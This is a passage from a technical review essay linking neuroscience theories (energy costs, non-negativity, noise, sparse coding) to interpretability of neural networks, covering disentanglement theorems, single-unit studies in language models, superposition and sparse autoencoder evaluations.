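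If contravariance is right, networks probably rely on texture because labelling photographs is too easy. Texture is enough to get most answers right, so networks can solve the task in a way that people don't. A harder task, in which texture often misleads, should push networks towards shape without help from biology. The Platonic hypothesis suggests that more data and capacity should eventually have the same effect, whatever the task. On the Umwelt hypothesis, the network needs visual experience or goals more like ours. Whittington and Dorrell's theory suggests adding an energy cost to a network that already has non-negative units, although they are least confident about vision. The sceptical view makes no prediction about the cause. If engineers who only wanted reliable classifiers ended up with networks that use shape, a sceptic would take that as a sign that shape is a good solution.

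Lu and colleagues (2025), whom Bosch and colleagues cite, trained networks on a "visual diet" modelled on human development and obtained robust, shape-based vision. This result fits the Umwelt hypothesis, but contravariance would also predict it if the diet made the task harder, which is possible, particularly if the early images are degraded. Separating the two explanations requires a second diet that is just as hard but unlike anything a child sees. Researchers could check that the difficulty matches by narrowing a layer until performance fails, which estimates how many units the task requires. Shape-based vision would favour the Umwelt hypothesis if it appeared only under the human diet, and contravariance if it appeared under both.

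## Energy cost and neurons that code for one variable

Neuroscientists often describe a neuron by the one thing that makes it fire, such as an edge at a particular angle or a place in a room. Many neurons instead respond to a combination of variables, a property called mixed selectivity. The hypothesis that a single neuron stands for a single meaningful variable appeals to people who study artificial networks because they could then interpret a network one unit at a time.

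Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, explain why a neuron might code for only one variable. Their explanation requires both non-negativity and an energy cost on activity and connection weights. It is a good test of transfer because an artificial network can easily have one constraint without the other.

### Two neurons in a square room

Suppose two neurons encode an animal's position in a square room. Let a be its position from west to east and b its position from south to north, each running from −1 to 1, with every place equally likely. One neuron could encode a and the other b. Or they could encode the mixtures (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, which rotates the axes by 45 degrees. The next layer can recover a and b from either code, using weights of the same total size.

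Energy here is the average squared activity, added over the two neurons. Since a² and b² each average 1/3, the separate code uses 2/3, or 0.67. The mixed code uses the same amount, as in the earlier example of rotated axes, so saving energy gives no reason to give each variable its own neuron as long as activity can be negative.

If activity can't be negative, each neuron needs a baseline high enough to keep its activity at or above zero. The neuron for a needs a baseline of 1, because a falls as low as −1, and it uses 1/3 + 1 = 4/3 units of energy. The neuron for b uses the same amount, so the total is 8/3, or 2.67. The mixed neurons need higher baselines. In the south-west corner a and b are both −1, so (a + b)/√2 is −√2. With a baseline of √2, that neuron uses 1/3 + 2 = 7/3. The other mixed neuron reaches −√2 in the north-west corner, so it also uses 7/3, and the total is 14/3, or 4.67.

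Whittington and colleagues prove the general result for independent variables that all have variance σ² and range from −r to r. If M_jk is the weight that neuron j gives to variable k, the lowest possible energy is

(1 + r²/σ²) × V + 2r² × (the sum of |M_jk| × |M_jl| over all neurons j and all pairs of variables k and l).

V is the total variance of the activity. The theorem holds it fixed because otherwise the neurons could save energy by falling silent. Only the second term depends on mixing, and it is zero exactly when no neuron codes for more than one variable. In the square room, the second term is 2, the difference between 4.67 and 2.67.

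The weight penalty stops a network from reducing its energy just by rescaling. If only activity counted toward energy, the network could halve all its activities, double the weights that read them out, and produce the same output with a quarter of the energy.

In a second theorem, the network receives only mixtures of the variables and has to reproduce them. In the linear code that uses the least energy, each neuron still represents one underlying variable, at least when the mixing treats them all evenly. Whittington and colleagues tested this with small linear networks whose inputs and targets were both mixtures of six variables. With all the constraints in place, separate groups of hidden units learned to represent separate variables. When the team removed any one constraint, the units mixed the variables. A penalty that encouraged sparse firing also failed to separate them.

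Whittington and colleagues also trained deeper ReLU networks on cubed inputs, so the networks had to undo a nonlinear distortion. Only the later layers separated the variables. The researchers conjecture that separation begins once a layer's activity is roughly linear in the variables, which the early layers can't achieve.

### The range of the data

Now suppose the room is a diamond, containing only the places where |a| + |b| ≤ 1. The variance of a drops to 1/6, but a still reaches −1 in the western corner, so it needs a baseline of 1. The energy cost of the separate code is 2 × (1/6 + 1), or 2.33. The sum a + b never falls below −1, so the mixed neurons need baselines of only 1/√2. Their energy cost is 2 × (1/6 + 1/2), or 1.33, which is now lower than that of the separate code.

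| Room | Can activity be negative? | One variable per neuron | 45-degree mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | Yes | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Square | No | 2.67 | 4.67 |
| Diamond | Yes | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Diamond | No | 2.33 | 1.33 |

This result is less strange given that a diamond is a square turned by 45 degrees. The "mixed" neurons code for the animal's position along the walls of the diamond, so they would count as pure if an experimenter measured position along the walls instead of from west to east. The energy argument predicts that neurons will align with the axes that suit the shape of the data, which may not be the variables an experimenter has in mind.

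Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, found the exact condition for linear networks. Take two variables s₁ and s₂, measured from their averages, and flip the sign of any that reaches further below its average than above it. The cheapest code gives each neuron one variable if and only if, for every pair of non-zero weights w₁ and w₂,

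(lowest value of w₁s₁ + w₂s₂)² + 2w₁w₂ × (average of s₁s₂) > (w₁ × lowest value of s₁)² + (w₂ × lowest value of s₂)².

The left side is the baseline energy of a mixed neuron, adjusted for correlation, and the right side is the baseline energy of the two pure neurons that would replace it. With both weights equal to 1, the inequality holds for the square room (4 > 2) but fails for the diamond (1 > 2), and one failure is enough to make mixing more energy-efficient than splitting.

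An equivalent test is to draw the ellipse defined by the variables' lowest values and their correlation. The neurons separate the variables if the tightest convex outline around the data encloses this ellipse. For both rooms the ellipse is a circle of radius 1, which fits inside the square but extends beyond the diamond. If the square's corners were gradually cut off, mixing would save energy only after the cuts went past the point where the shape was a regular octagon.

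Whittington and colleagues had assumed that the variables were statistically independent, but the condition shows that a weaker assumption is enough. Variables can be strongly correlated and still get separate neurons, provided that their extreme values sometimes occur together. In the diamond, a and b are uncorrelated, yet the best code mixes them. The condition also doesn't depend on the energy use of weights relative to activity, so the exact size of the energy budget isn't important in this setting. The condition depends only on the edges of the data, and Dorrell and colleagues built a dataset in which removing a single point switched the best code from separate to mixed.

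### The what-and-where network

Dorrell and colleagues also trained nonlinear networks on a task modelled on the brain's separate pathways for what an object is and where it is. Each input was a 9-by-9 image with one pixel lit. The network had 25 hidden units and two outputs. One output gave which of nine blocks contained the pixel ("where"), and the other gave the pixel's position inside that block ("what"). With ReLU units, which keep activity non-negative, and an energy penalty on squared activities and weights, the hidden units divided into two groups, one for each output. Without non-negativity and the energy penalty, each unit responded to both "what" and "where". The researchers removed these two constraints together, so the evidence that both are necessary comes from the linear networks, where they removed one at a time.

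The team then changed which what-and-where pairs appeared in training. Leaving out a single pair in one corner of the range had no effect, but leaving out more of that corner made units mix the two variables. When the team removed pairs along the diagonals instead, the units stayed separate, even after every corner had lost a pair. Repeating some pairs, so that "what" and "where" became correlated, caused less mixing than removing enough of a corner to make the two equally dependent. These results match the theory's predictions quite closely, although the proofs don't cover nonlinear networks.

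The condition may also explain why two experiments on rodents disagreed about neurons that code for position in the entorhinal cortex, a region involved in navigation. In one experiment the neurons kept coding for position alone when rewards were present, and in the other they came to mix position with reward. Position and reward were correlated in both experiments, so independence can't explain the difference. But in the first, the animals sometimes foraged for randomly placed rewards, which made every combination of position and reward possible, while the second used fixed reward sites, which ruled some combinations out. Dorrell and colleagues reproduced the difference in linear recurrent networks. The units kept coding for position and reward separately as the share of rooms with fixed rewards increased, and mixed the two only when every room had fixed rewards.

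The theory assumes that the network reproduces its data perfectly, so even a combination that almost never occurs affects the prediction. Real networks make some errors. Dorrell and colleagues used four data points at the corners of a square, one of which came up 1% of the time. Their network separated the two variables when errors were penalized heavily, but when errors were penalized less, it mixed them, as if the rare corner were absent from the data.

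### Nonlinear codes

The original proof of the second theorem contained an error, which Jacob Zavatone-Veth spotted. The corrected version of the paper limits the theorem to linear codes and gives a counterexample for nonlinear ones. In the square room it works as follows. Two neurons share the job of reporting (a + b)/√2, with one firing when it is positive and the other when it is negative. Two more do the same for (a − b)/√2. No neuron needs a baseline, and the total energy is only 0.67. A linear code with read-out weights of the same total size costs at least 1.33. (This is half the earlier 2.67 because the comparison allows larger read-out weights.)

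The corrected paper proves that no non-negative code with these read-out weights can have an energy cost below 0.67. Opposing pairs that carry a and b separately also have an energy cost of 0.67. So when neurons work in opposing pairs, the squared energy cost again does not depend on the axes, just as when activity could be negative. This leaves a serious gap in the argument for transfer, since ReLU networks can easily form such pairs. The case for nonlinear networks rests on experiments with small networks and simple variables.

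### When the cost changes the algorithm

So far, energy has determined only how the units divide up a fixed set of variables. In twisted XOR, the XOR variant described earlier, Δ sets how far the third coordinate separates the labels, and this determines which algorithm uses less energy. Whittington and Dorrell calculate each solution's energy use in squared weights.

The two-unit solution uses only the third coordinate. Each unit has input weight α and output weight β, and the output is correct when αβΔ = 1. The sum of the squared weights, 2(α² + β²), is smallest when α = β = 1/√Δ, where it equals 4/Δ. In the four-unit solution, each unit points at one of the four data points, which all lie √(2 + Δ²) from the origin. The same reasoning gives a minimum sum of squared weights of 8/√(2 + Δ²).

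When Δ is 1, the two-unit solution has an energy cost of 4 and the four-unit solution has an energy cost of 4.62. When Δ is 0.5, the energy costs are 8 and 5.33, respectively. They are equal at Δ = √(2/3), about 0.82.

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Make Haste Slowly*, derived exactly the same crossover from their learning-speed explanation. They trained their ReLU networks from very small weights, with a loss that contained only the prediction error, so the switch doesn't require an explicit energy cost. The two derivations probably agree because both involve comparing 2Δ with √(2 + Δ²). In the learning-speed derivation, this comparison determines which solution grows faster early in training, since a solution grows faster the more strongly its inputs correlate with the labels. In the energy derivation, it comes from setting the two weight costs equal.

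Whittington and Dorrell's calculation does not penalise activity. Adding an activity penalty would favour the two-unit solution, whose hidden activity is lower. If average squared activity were penalised as heavily as squared weights, the crossover would move from 0.82 to about 0.69. The energy account's prediction therefore depends on which kind of energy is counted, and so far the example supports only the weight penalty.

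Jarvis and colleagues' second task gives less support to the idea of one variable per unit, and it shows that non-negative units alone don't guarantee separation. Their ReLU networks received an object and a context and had to produce the object's properties, some of which depended on the context. The hidden units formed groups that were each active in two of the three contexts, and the other groups cancelled out each group's errors. The networks learned this highly structured but mixed arrangement because reusing units reduced the loss fastest. Adding contexts or hidden layers strengthened the effect.

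### Which conditions hold in language models

As Dorrell and colleagues point out, two of their constraints have common counterparts in machine learning: ReLU units and a weight penalty, usually called weight decay. Current language models often lack the first. In the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, a feed-forward unit multiplies two weighted sums of its input:

activity = σ(g) × u.

σ acts on g roughly as ReLU would, but u can have either sign, so the unit can be strongly negative or strongly positive. It therefore doesn't need the baseline that made mixing use more energy.

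Weight decay doesn't make up for this. Dorrell and colleagues prove that, for linear codes in which each variable has a fixed strength, the weight cost is lowest whenever the variables are encoded along directions at right angles to each other. Both one variable per neuron and the 45-degree mixture meet this condition. They differ in activity cost, but standard language-model training includes no explicit activity cost.

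The data may also be a problem, because many text properties rarely occur in certain combinations. For example, very formal writing is rarely full of slang, so a model that tolerates some error could ignore that case. Even a language model with all the biological constraints might therefore mix many of the variables that interest us. The energy theory gives little reason to expect single-variable units in language models as people train them now.

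### Single units in large models

Researchers have nevertheless found a good deal of structure in single units. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. They ranked feed-forward units by their estimated influence on the choice between, say, "is" and "are", kept the top ones, and set all the others to their average activity. Keeping about 200 units preserved the behaviour almost completely. A sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activity in terms of a large dictionary of learned features, did no better.

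The most informative comparison is with the output of the feed-forward block, where the model has already mixed the units together and written the result in coordinates that no nonlinearity acts on individually. Circuits built from these coordinates were about 100 times larger than circuits built from the units. Arora and colleagues suggest that the unit-by-unit nonlinearity makes the units a privileged basis, which is close to what contravariance theory predicts. Llama's units can be negative, so non-negativity isn't the reason. But a small circuit doesn't imply that each unit has one meaning, because a unit could help with verb agreement and also do several unrelated jobs.

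Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, tested more directly how easy units are to interpret in Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They treated each unit as two features, one for positive activity and one for negative. When they considered only the inputs that activated each unit most strongly, the units were about as easy to interpret as the features of a transcoder, a network trained to imitate a feed-forward block using a sparse dictionary. When they sampled from the full range of activity, the units did noticeably worse. A unit can therefore seem to code for one thing if a researcher checks only its strongest responses.

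They also found that many transcoder features are copies of single units. These copies account for around half or more of all feature activity in the late layers of most of the models, but they are rare in early layers. The pattern resembles Whittington and colleagues' deep networks, where only later layers separated the variables, although matching a dictionary feature is a looser standard than coding for one variable. Single units were poor at representing very specific things. In a test of 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase about 76% of the time, while the best unit in dense models almost never did.

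Several other studies find specialised units but don't show that each one codes for a single variable. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which small sets of units carried out rules of thumb for arithmetic, such as detecting that a number falls within a given range. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language and formal, physical and social reasoning depend on largely distinct sets of units. Neuroscientists sometimes explain such divisions in the brain by the energy saved when few neurons are active. That explanation can't apply directly to a language model, so either something else produces the division in models or the division has more than one cause.

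*Complete or Sparse* (2026) found that the more interpretable a unit was in four image networks, the more likely it was to have a counterpart in another of them. This held for all twelve ordered pairs. The relationship was also positive between the visual cortices of two macaques, and weaker between language models. Two of the image networks were transformers, whose units can take negative values, so strict non-negativity again seems unnecessary. A unit that appears in several systems is more likely to reflect the structure of the data than an accident of training.

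In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) came closest to testing non-negativity directly. They trained recurrent networks on eleven cognitive tasks, using either softplus units, whose activity is always positive, or tanh units, whose activity can be positive or negative. They then tried to damage one task while sparing another that shared no computation with it. Ablating selected units worked well in the softplus networks (selectivity score 0.59) but failed in the tanh networks (0.00). When they rotated the axes of the tanh networks and ablated directions instead of units, the score rose to 0.37, and a more flexible linear map raised it to 0.47. The tanh networks therefore kept the tasks partly separate, though not in separate units. This fits the energy theory well, but tanh also differs from softplus in levelling off at both ends,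 so non-negativity may not be the only cause.

Saha and colleagues similarly found that grammar and meaning occupied different directions in language models, even though they shared units. Their main evidence was that sentences with similar grammar lay close together along one set of directions, while paraphrases lay close together along another. This is weaker evidence than an ablation because it shows that the model represents this information but doesn't show that the model uses it.

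Feed-forward units, especially in later layers, are therefore a reasonable place to start reading single units in a language model, but coordinates of the residual stream are not. Researchers should examine positive and negative activity separately and include weak responses as well as the strongest ones. A unit that still looks mixed may be responding to something they haven't measured. Dorrell and colleagues showed this with a network that tracked three objects whose positions were correlated. Each unit coded for one object, but when the analysis left out the third object, that object's units looked like mixtures of the other two.

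## Sparse activity: energy, noise or the structure of the data

Most neurons in the brain are silent at any given moment. *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise* (Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that about 15% fire at a time. Many neuroscientists explain this sparse activity by the energy it saves. If that were the whole explanation, we could learn little from sparse activity about artificial networks, where an active unit takes no more energy to run than a silent one. Yet sparse coding, the theory developed around this finding, is the basis for one of the most popular methods for interpreting language models.

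### A sparse code for photographs

In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, asked whether sparseness alone could explain the edge detectors in V1. They treated a small patch of a photograph as a weighted sum of basis functions:

I(x, y) ≈ Σ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y).

Each φᵢ is a little picture, and the coefficient aᵢ is how much of that picture the patch contains. The coefficients play the part of neural activity, although they can be negative. Learning minimises

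E = Σ [I(x, y) − Σ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)]² + λ Σ S(aᵢ/σ).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on activity, where λ sets the penalty's weight and σ is a scaling constant. The main experiment used S(x) = log(1 + x²), and other functions gave similar results. With σ = 1, two coefficients of 1 have a total penalty of 2 × log 2, or 1.39. Coefficients of √2 and 0 have the same total squared activity but a penalty of only log 3, or 1.10. The penalty therefore favors a few strong coefficients over many weak ones.

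During training, the program finds the coefficients for each patch that minimize E while the basis functions stay fixed. After every 100 patches, it adjusts the basis functions slightly to reduce the remaining error. Olshausen and Field trained 192 basis functions on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of natural scenes. Nearly all became short edges, each with its own position, angle and scale. On average, they were 1.3 times as long as they were wide, while the receptive fields of simple cells in V1 are about twice as long as they are wide. Principal components analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance and has no sparsity penalty, gave patterns that spread across the whole patch and mostly didn't resemble the receptive fields of any known cortical cells.

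One can read the model's penalty as representing the energy that neural activity uses. Olshausen and Field instead justified it by conjecturing that a small number of elements from a large set is enough to describe any image. On that reading, the penalty expresses a probability distribution in which most coefficients are close to zero for most images. The equation is the same either way, so the model's success in fitting V1 can't tell us which reading is right.

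### What each explanation predicts

The energy explanation is that spikes take a lot of energy, so the brain uses few of them. Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues put spikes at about 20% of the brain's energy use, less than the first estimate but still a lot. A network without this energy constraint should use as many units as help with its task and become sparse only if someone penalises activity.

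Brain activity may also be sparse because sparse codes resist noise. When a neuron's input is far below its firing threshold, small random changes in the input don't affect its output, so a population of mostly silent neurons passes on less noise. If this explanation is right, ordinary artificial networks should again be dense, because they have almost no internal noise. But they should become sparse when trained with noise, even without a penalty on activity.

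Sparseness may also come from the structure of the data. A photograph shows only a few of the many kinds of object that exist, and a sentence mentions only a few of the many possible topics. A system that represents each kind of object or topic separately will have few of these representations active at once, however much energy activity takes. This explanation predicts that few features will be active at once in an ordinary network, but most units could still be active if the network spreads each feature over many units. It is the only one of the three explanations that gives a reason to look for a sparse code in a language model that nobody trained to be sparse.

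### Training with noise

Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues tested the noise explanation on autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input. Most had a single hidden layer of 10,000 ReLU units. The input was a small colour photograph from the CIFAR-10 dataset with random noise added, and the target was the clean picture. Some networks received the raw pixels, and others received a 256-number summary computed by a previously trained network. The loss contained only the reconstruction error.

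Researchers already knew that training with a little noise is roughly equivalent to penalising a network's sensitivity to its input. But networks trained with that penalty instead of noise developed neither sparse activity nor V1-like receptive fields. The team therefore worked out the effect of noise without assuming it was small, and found that noise adds three implicit terms to the loss, which reward sparse activity, a wide margin around the threshold, and specialised weights.

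All three come from ReLU's effect on noise. Suppose noise adds a random error with standard deviation s to a unit's input sum z. If z is far above zero, the unit passes on the whole error, which has variance s². If z is −2s, the average squared error in the unit's output is only about 0.6% of s². Noise therefore adds less to the loss when units are off by default.

The margin matters because ReLU cuts off errors on only one side of zero. This makes the unit's average activity too high, by 0.40s when z is zero but by less than 0.01s when z is 2s away on either side. So a unit works best when z jumps from well below the threshold to well above it. Enlarging the weights alone doesn't widen the margin relative to the error, because both grow by the same factor.

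The pressure to specialise comes from pairs of units. Two units with similar incoming weights receive similar errors, which can add up in the output, so they do better if they respond to different things in the data.

The networks behaved as the derivation predicts. With more noise, fewer units were active for each picture, and the units' offsets all drifted to about the same negative value. When the team gave all the units one shared offset, performance and sparsity hardly changed. The team compares this shared offset to inhibitory interneurons, which silence all but the most active neurons around them.

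In the networks trained on pixels, moderate noise was enough for receptive fields to form. Some units became edge detectors like those in V1, and others developed the centre-surround pattern of retinal cells, which respond to the contrast between a spot and the ring around it. The team judged the resemblance by eye rather than measuring it. A sparsity penalty without noise produced edges and textures but no centre-surround units, so noise doesn't simply act like a penalty on energy use. The penalty also left most units permanently silent, which amounts to a smaller, densely active network. Noise made the code sparse while every unit was still in use, although some units later became permanently silent with one common optimiser.

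The effect held for several image collections, for Gaussian and Laplace noise, and for layers of 100 to 100,000 units. It also appeared in small language models with three transformer blocks:

| Block | Units active without noise | Units active after noisy training |
|---|---|---|
| First | 17% | 6% |
| Second | 18% | 2% |
| Third | 30% | 13% |

The language models stayed sparse after the team removed the noise, and they performed about as well as before. In other networks, units with tanh or sigmoid functions did not become sparse. One set of networks trained by plain gradient descent on the 256-number summaries also did not become sparse, with about half the units staying active. AlexNet's accuracy on new images fell from 82% to about 62%, and its apparent sparsity came from dead units.

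Even with no noise and no energy cost, these language models had 17% to 30% of their units active (left-hand column of the table). That is not far from the brain's estimated 15%, which complicates the usual contrast between sparse brains and dense networks. An image classifier in the same study had 66% active. An ordinary network's sparsity seems to depend heavily on its task and design.

Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that noise may be the main reason for sparse coding in brains, with energy savings as an added benefit. Their experiments support the narrower claim that noise is sufficient to produce it. A penalty on activity is also sufficient, and the two causes are hard to separate in a brain because unreliable synapses may save energy. Noise also leads to sparse coding only when the data are suitable. An edge detector copes well with noise because the structure of photographs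 produces a few very strong responses and many weak ones, so a threshold can separate the signal from the noise.

The team also hoped that noisy training might produce units with a single meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), published a few months later, makes this less likely. It describes attempts at the AI company Anthropic to train language models with very sparse activity, including some with only one active unit at a time. The units still had mixed meanings. These attempts did not use noise, but the Anthropic team's explanation for this doesn't depend on how the sparseness arises.

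A simple example is a model with one on-off unit and four equally common features, A to D, that never occur together. Each feature predicts a different next word. If the unit responds only to A, the model predicts the right word for A but splits its probability evenly among three words the rest of the time, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the unit responds to either A or B, the model always splits its probability between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training will favour the unit that responds to two features because its loss is lower.

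### Sparse features in dense activity

If sparse units don't have to be meaningful units, the search moves to features that are sparse along other directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed how a network can store such features. Their toy network squeezes a list of features x into a shorter list h and then tries to restore it:

h = Wx, y = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

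Each column of W is the direction the network gives to one feature. With five features and two dimensions, how many features the network stored and how it arranged them depended on how often they were active. When they were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and did not store the other three. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

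The pentagon shows why features must rarely be active. Its neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. If the directions all have length 1 and only the first feature is active, with a strength of 1, Wᵀh is 1 for that feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. ReLU removes the negative values, and a small negative offset removes the 0.31s. But if the first and third features are active together, their outputs are only 0.19 each, and the strongest output, 0.62, is for the second, which is absent. Two or more features coincide in about 8% of cases if each is active 10% of the time, which the network can tolerate, but in 81% of cases if each is active half the time.

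Larger spaces have much more room because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The mathematics is that of compressed sensing, which can often recover a long list of numbers from a much shorter one if most of the long list is zero. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far their results apply to real networks. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), a recent study of the same model, separates full representation, where every feature has a direction, from partial representation, where the network stores more features than it has dimensions but still drops some. It defines the boundary by counting the features whose directions are clearly longer than zero. If a real network is in the partial state, no analysis of its activity can find the features it dropped.

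### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder tries to reverse superposition. It takes the activity x of one layer and rewrites it as a sum of features from a large dictionary:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · (x − c) + bᵢ), x̂ = c + Σ fᵢdᵢ.

The number fᵢ is the strength of feature i, dᵢ is its direction, and wᵢ, bᵢ and c are further weights and offsets that the autoencoder learns. Its loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

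This is almost Olshausen and Field's 1996 objective, with the layer's activity in place of the photograph and the directions dᵢ in place of the basis functions. But features can't be negative, and the autoencoder calculates them in a single step, whereas their program searched for the best coefficients for every patch. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues preferred the simpler calculation partly because a stronger search might find features that the language model can't access.

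The term λ Σ fᵢ penalizes activity only in the autoencoder, which researchers train after the language model is finished, so it does not make the language model's own activity sparse. The method can find the model's own features only if that activity was already a sum of a few features. The reason to expect this is that most things a text can be about are rare. For instance, only 0.13% of tokens in the training data of the model that the Anthropic team studied were in Arabic script. If metabolism were the only cause of sparse codes, there would be no reason to expect one in a language model.

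Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) develop this idea in *From superposition to sparse codes*. They assume that a few hidden variables, such as the presence of an elephant or a pink ball, generate each picture. Under certain conditions, theorems guarantee that a network trained to classify the pictures will represent those variables linearly, even though the steps in between are nonlinear. If the variables are also sparse, compressed sensing can recover them. To illustrate, they added a network's activity for a picture of an elephant to its activity for a picture of a pink ball. The sum resembled the activity for a picture of both.

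The conditions are demanding. For example, all the hidden variables must matter for the network's task, and training must have found the best possible solution. A study that Klindt and colleagues review gives more direct evidence that sparse codes make sense to people. Participants had to spot the intruder among words that scored highly on the same dimension of a word representation. They succeeded 57% of the time with the original dimensions and 71% with sparse ones.

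### What autoencoders recovered

The simplest test uses artificial data whose features the experimenter already knows. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, generated such data from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. For each true feature, they found the most similar direction in the autoencoder's dictionary. The match was almost perfect as long as λ was within a nearly tenfold range. Dictionaries up to eight times larger than necessary worked nearly as well.

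With λ too low, the autoencoder reconstructed the data accurately but found the wrong features, so a low reconstruction error did not guarantee that the features were right. *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* reports that other researchers reproduced the toy result. The Conjecture team's results on a small language model differed enough from those on the toy data that the team could not tell whether it had found the model's real features.

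Bricken, Templeton and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 4,096 features on eight billion samples of activity from the 512 feed-forward units of a one-layer language model. One of the team scored features and units, without knowing which was which, on how well a clear description fitted their weak and strong responses. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for units, and anything above 8 was fairly easy to interpret. When the team replaced the units' activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the benefit it got from the feed-forward layer.

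One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 81% of the tokens that activated it and 98% of those that activated it strongly. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. No single unit matched this feature, and the closest one responded to a mixture of languages. A second model with different starting weights had a very similar feature (correlation 0.91). The autoencoder is trained only on the layer's activity, not on the model's output, so the effect on Arabic predictions is good evidence that the model uses the feature.

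The number of features in the model was less certain. An autoencoder with 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. An autoencoder with 4,096 features had three for base64, and larger ones had more. The team suspects that such features belong to families and that a small autoencoder combines each family into a single feature.

### Features in untrained models

Language itself contains rare, recognisable things, so an autoencoder might find interpretable features in a model that has learned nothing. The Anthropic team checked this by shuffling the weights of their one-layer model. The resulting features mostly responded to single tokens, and the team couldn't make much sense of the others.

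Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the check on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared autoencoders for the trained models with autoencoders for the same models with random weights, taking 100 features from each. Another language model described each feature, then used the description to judge which words in new passages activated it. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The scores dropped almost to chance when the researchers gave every occurrence of a word new random numbers, so that the model received no consistent input. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones, which agrees with the one-layer result.

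Heap and colleagues offer a reason why random weights might preserve features. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of causes and D gives each one a direction. A layer of random weights W turns this into Wx = (WD)z, which is the same sparse list with new directions. A random network might also add sparseness, since in their toy experiments the outputs looked fairly sparse even when the inputs did not.

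The result counts against the scores, but it partly supports the data explanation of sparseness. If the features come from sparse causes in the text, they should also appear in an untrained network with no noise and no pressure to save energy. Finding them doesn't show that the model learned anything.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained models, as one would expect if features become more abstract. It stayed low in random models, where one feature, for instance, responded to the word "small" and another to "tasks". Earlier researchers also found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that useful chess concepts,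 such as a fork by a knight, are not necessarily rare in the data, so sparseness in the input would be less helpful in chess.

### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language models alone and randomised parts of the autoencoders. In one version they allowed each feature's direction to move only a limited distance from its random starting point, to a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Across several measures, autoencoders with random parts came close to fully trained ones:

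| Measure | With random parts | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a concept from single features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These numbers do less damage to the standard measures than they first appear to. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that starting point. This leaves a lot of room for learning in a space of more than 2,000 dimensions, where two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the variance explained fell to 0.58 and the score for changing facts fell to about 0.6. Concept detection hardly suffered, probably because some of the tens of thousands of random features will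 match almost any concept by chance.

Their test on artificial data is more worrying. It had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, or 32 features per dimension compared with the Conjecture team's two, and about 20 were active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four current autoencoder designs each explained about 71% of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each input and sets the others to zero, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other designs almost none.

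### The geometry that a design assumes

The gap between TopK and the other designs fits an argument in *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025). *Projecting Assumptions* proves that how an autoencoder switches its features on and off limits the shape of the region where a feature can be active. A feature can therefore match a concept only if the concept occupies a region of that shape in the layer's activity.

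| Design | How it selects features | What it assumes about concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Keeps every positive value | A flat boundary separates each concept from the rest |
| JumpReLU | Keeps values above a learned threshold | The same |
| TopK | Keeps a fixed number of the strongest | Concepts differ in angle and all need the same number of dimensions |

Each feature in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data had one dimension, and the number of features active at a time was always close to 20, the number TopK kept. The data therefore suited TopK unusually well.

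Concepts in real models don't all meet these assumptions. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions, while a concept such as truth may need only one. Hindupur and colleagues made artificial clusters of points representing concepts and scored how well the best feature matched each cluster, with 1 for a perfect match. ReLU and JumpReLU scored 1 on a cluster that a flat boundary could separate, but at most 0.5 on one it could not. In another test, the clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions, and TopK left more than 20% of a cluster's variance unexplained until it kept more features than the cluster had dimensions.

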